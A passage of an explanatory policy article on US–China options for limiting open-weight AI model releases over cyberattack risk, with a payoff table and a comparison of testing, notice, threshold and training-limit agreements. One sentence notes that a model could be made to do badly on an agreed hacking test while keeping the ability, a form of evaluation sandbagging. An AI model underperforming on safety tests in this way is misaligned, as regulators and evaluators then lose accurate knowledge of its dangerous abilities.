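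After the trip, Bessent also said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the Lima agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how it would work. It also doesn't apply to criminals who use downloaded models.

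By 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for the November round of the dialogue, and it is unclear whether a round took place outside the leaders' meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Why open weights are hard to limit by agreement

Publishing a model's weights is permanent, so an agreement has to work before a release. A government that discovers a violation afterward can complain or retaliate, but the model will remain available. Governments can reverse many of their decisions about weapons. Two countries that agree to cut their missiles, for example, can dismantle some and let inspectors count the rest.

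Even if Washington and Beijing trusted each other to use a published model responsibly, both would still have reason to fear that a ransomware gang or a smaller hostile state would download it. Developers in other countries can publish models too. Suppose ten laboratories around the world can build a dangerous model, and each, deciding independently, is 95 per cent likely to keep it private. The chance that all ten do so is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, which leaves about a 40 per cent chance that at least one publishes.

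In an invented example, two governments each decide whether to allow the release of a dangerous model. If either allows it, criminals everywhere get the model, and each country loses 5 points from the damage. A second release does no further damage, because the criminals already have what they need. A country that releases a model alone gains 2 points from new users and influence. If both release one, they share the users and gain 1 point each.

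| | China holds back | China publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | US 0, China 0 | US −5, China −3 |
| **United States publishes** | US −3, China −5 | US −4, China −4 |

A country that holds back while the other publishes fares worst, because it suffers all the damage and gets none of the users. The United States does better by matching China's choice. If China publishes, publishing gives the United States −4 rather than −5, and if China holds back, holding back gives it 0 rather than −3. Both countries prefer mutual restraint, but each needs confidence that the other will hold back. With these numbers, Washington should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that Beijing will too.

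The problem becomes harder if each government expects less damage, say a loss of only 1.5 points. A country that published alone would then gain half a point, so each would publish regardless of what the other did. Both would lose half a point, although they could have avoided any loss if both had held back. The two governments may therefore have to agree on how dangerous a model is before they can agree on what to do about it.

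The two countries' real positions are less equal than in the table. American companies already keep their strongest models closed, so a limit on publishing weights would hurt China more, and Beijing would want something in return. It might ask for advanced chips, but Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. It might ask for limits on closed models such as Mythos, which Chinese officials reportedly fear could be used to attack Chinese software. Bessent has ruled out slowing down, at least in public. He said American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

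### The case for thinking agreement is possible

Both governments have reason to fear the same criminals. A gang that can steal from a bank in Seoul can also try one in Shanghai or Chicago, and Chinese companies run much of the same software as American ones. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to China's account of the talks in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). Beijing's draft rules would ban the export of AI that creates malicious code, which suggests that its concern is sincere. Analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) also saw a shared risk, but they expected competition to hinder cooperation.

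Beijing could also enforce a promise about Chinese companies, since it can stop them from publishing weights, as Webster notes. Washington has less control over American developers, some of whom would probably challenge a ban in court.

A model with published weights is easier to inspect than a closed one. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out, they could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Anyone who has the weights can run every test without asking the developer or showing it the questions. Chinese officials cannot do that with Mythos, which is closed. A broken promise not to publish a model is also easy to notice, whereas a government could secretly train or use a closed model for months.

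Inspecting a model after its release helps governments understand a risk, but usually too late to prevent it. If inspectors find a dangerous ability a week after release, criminals have already had the model for a week. Inspection would be far more useful if testers received the weights before the public did.

### What could the two governments agree on?

| Agreement | What it would require | Main strength | Main weakness |
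|---|---|---|---|
| Shared testing | Compare methods and results | No company has to give anything up | Does not stop a release |
| Notice before release | Warn the other government some weeks ahead | Gives defenders time | Does not stop a release |
| Common threshold | Keep weights private above a set level of ability | Limits only the most dangerous models | Depends on tests that date quickly |
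| Limits on training | Restrict data or computing power | Acts before the model exists | Very hard to check |

Shared testing is the most modest option, and Bessent already expects some exchange of methods. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings said that cooperation might begin with non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could hold it back. The governments could agree on a set of tests, run them separately on the same published model and compare scores, without showing each other their own models. If CAISI and its Chinese counterpart got very different results for GLM-5.3, they could find out why before arguing about a more important model. They would have to choose the tests carefully, because an attacker can learn from a detailed hacking test.

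Chinese companies already give a kind of notice before releasing weights. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reported that Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights 11 days later, which gave the British and American testers just enough time. A formal agreement could set the notice period at, say, 30 days and extend it to American developers such as Amazon and Meta. The governments could send the notices through the incident channel they have already agreed to set up. Thirty days would be enough for many urgent repairs but would do little for hospital or factory equipment that owners seldom update. Developers would lose a month of the attention they seek from an open release, though they could sell API access in the meantime.

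A common threshold would be the first of these agreements to keep any weights private. The governments might agree that nobody should publish a model that completes "The Last Ones" in at least half of its attempts. Kimi K3, which succeeded once in ten attempts, could then be published, but the closed models that succeeded six and seven times could not. If the rule were instead that a model must never succeed, K3 would fail too, so a small change in wording could decide whether one of the year's most important open releases was allowed. Developers could also make a model do badly on the agreed test while leaving the ability in place for someone else to restore.

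Officials in both countries have proposed a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations for their own export rules. A threshold based on computing power or size would be simpler to apply, but it could easily miss dangerous models. NIST called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking at its release, yet it has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, less than a sixth of the two trillion in China's draft. A useful threshold would have to measure ability directly, and the governments would need to revise it as defences improved.

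Limits on training would go furthest, because they would keep dangerous models from being built and so protect against leaks and theft as well as deliberate release. They would also be the hardest to verify. Each government would have to know what happens inside the other's data centres, including secret ones, and neither is likely to allow inspections. Washington would be especially reluctant to accept general limits on computing power, which would hold back its closed models too. A narrower promise to leave hacking data out of open models is more realistic, since Moonshot has done this by choice with K3.1 Pro, although outsiders could restore some of the hacking ability.
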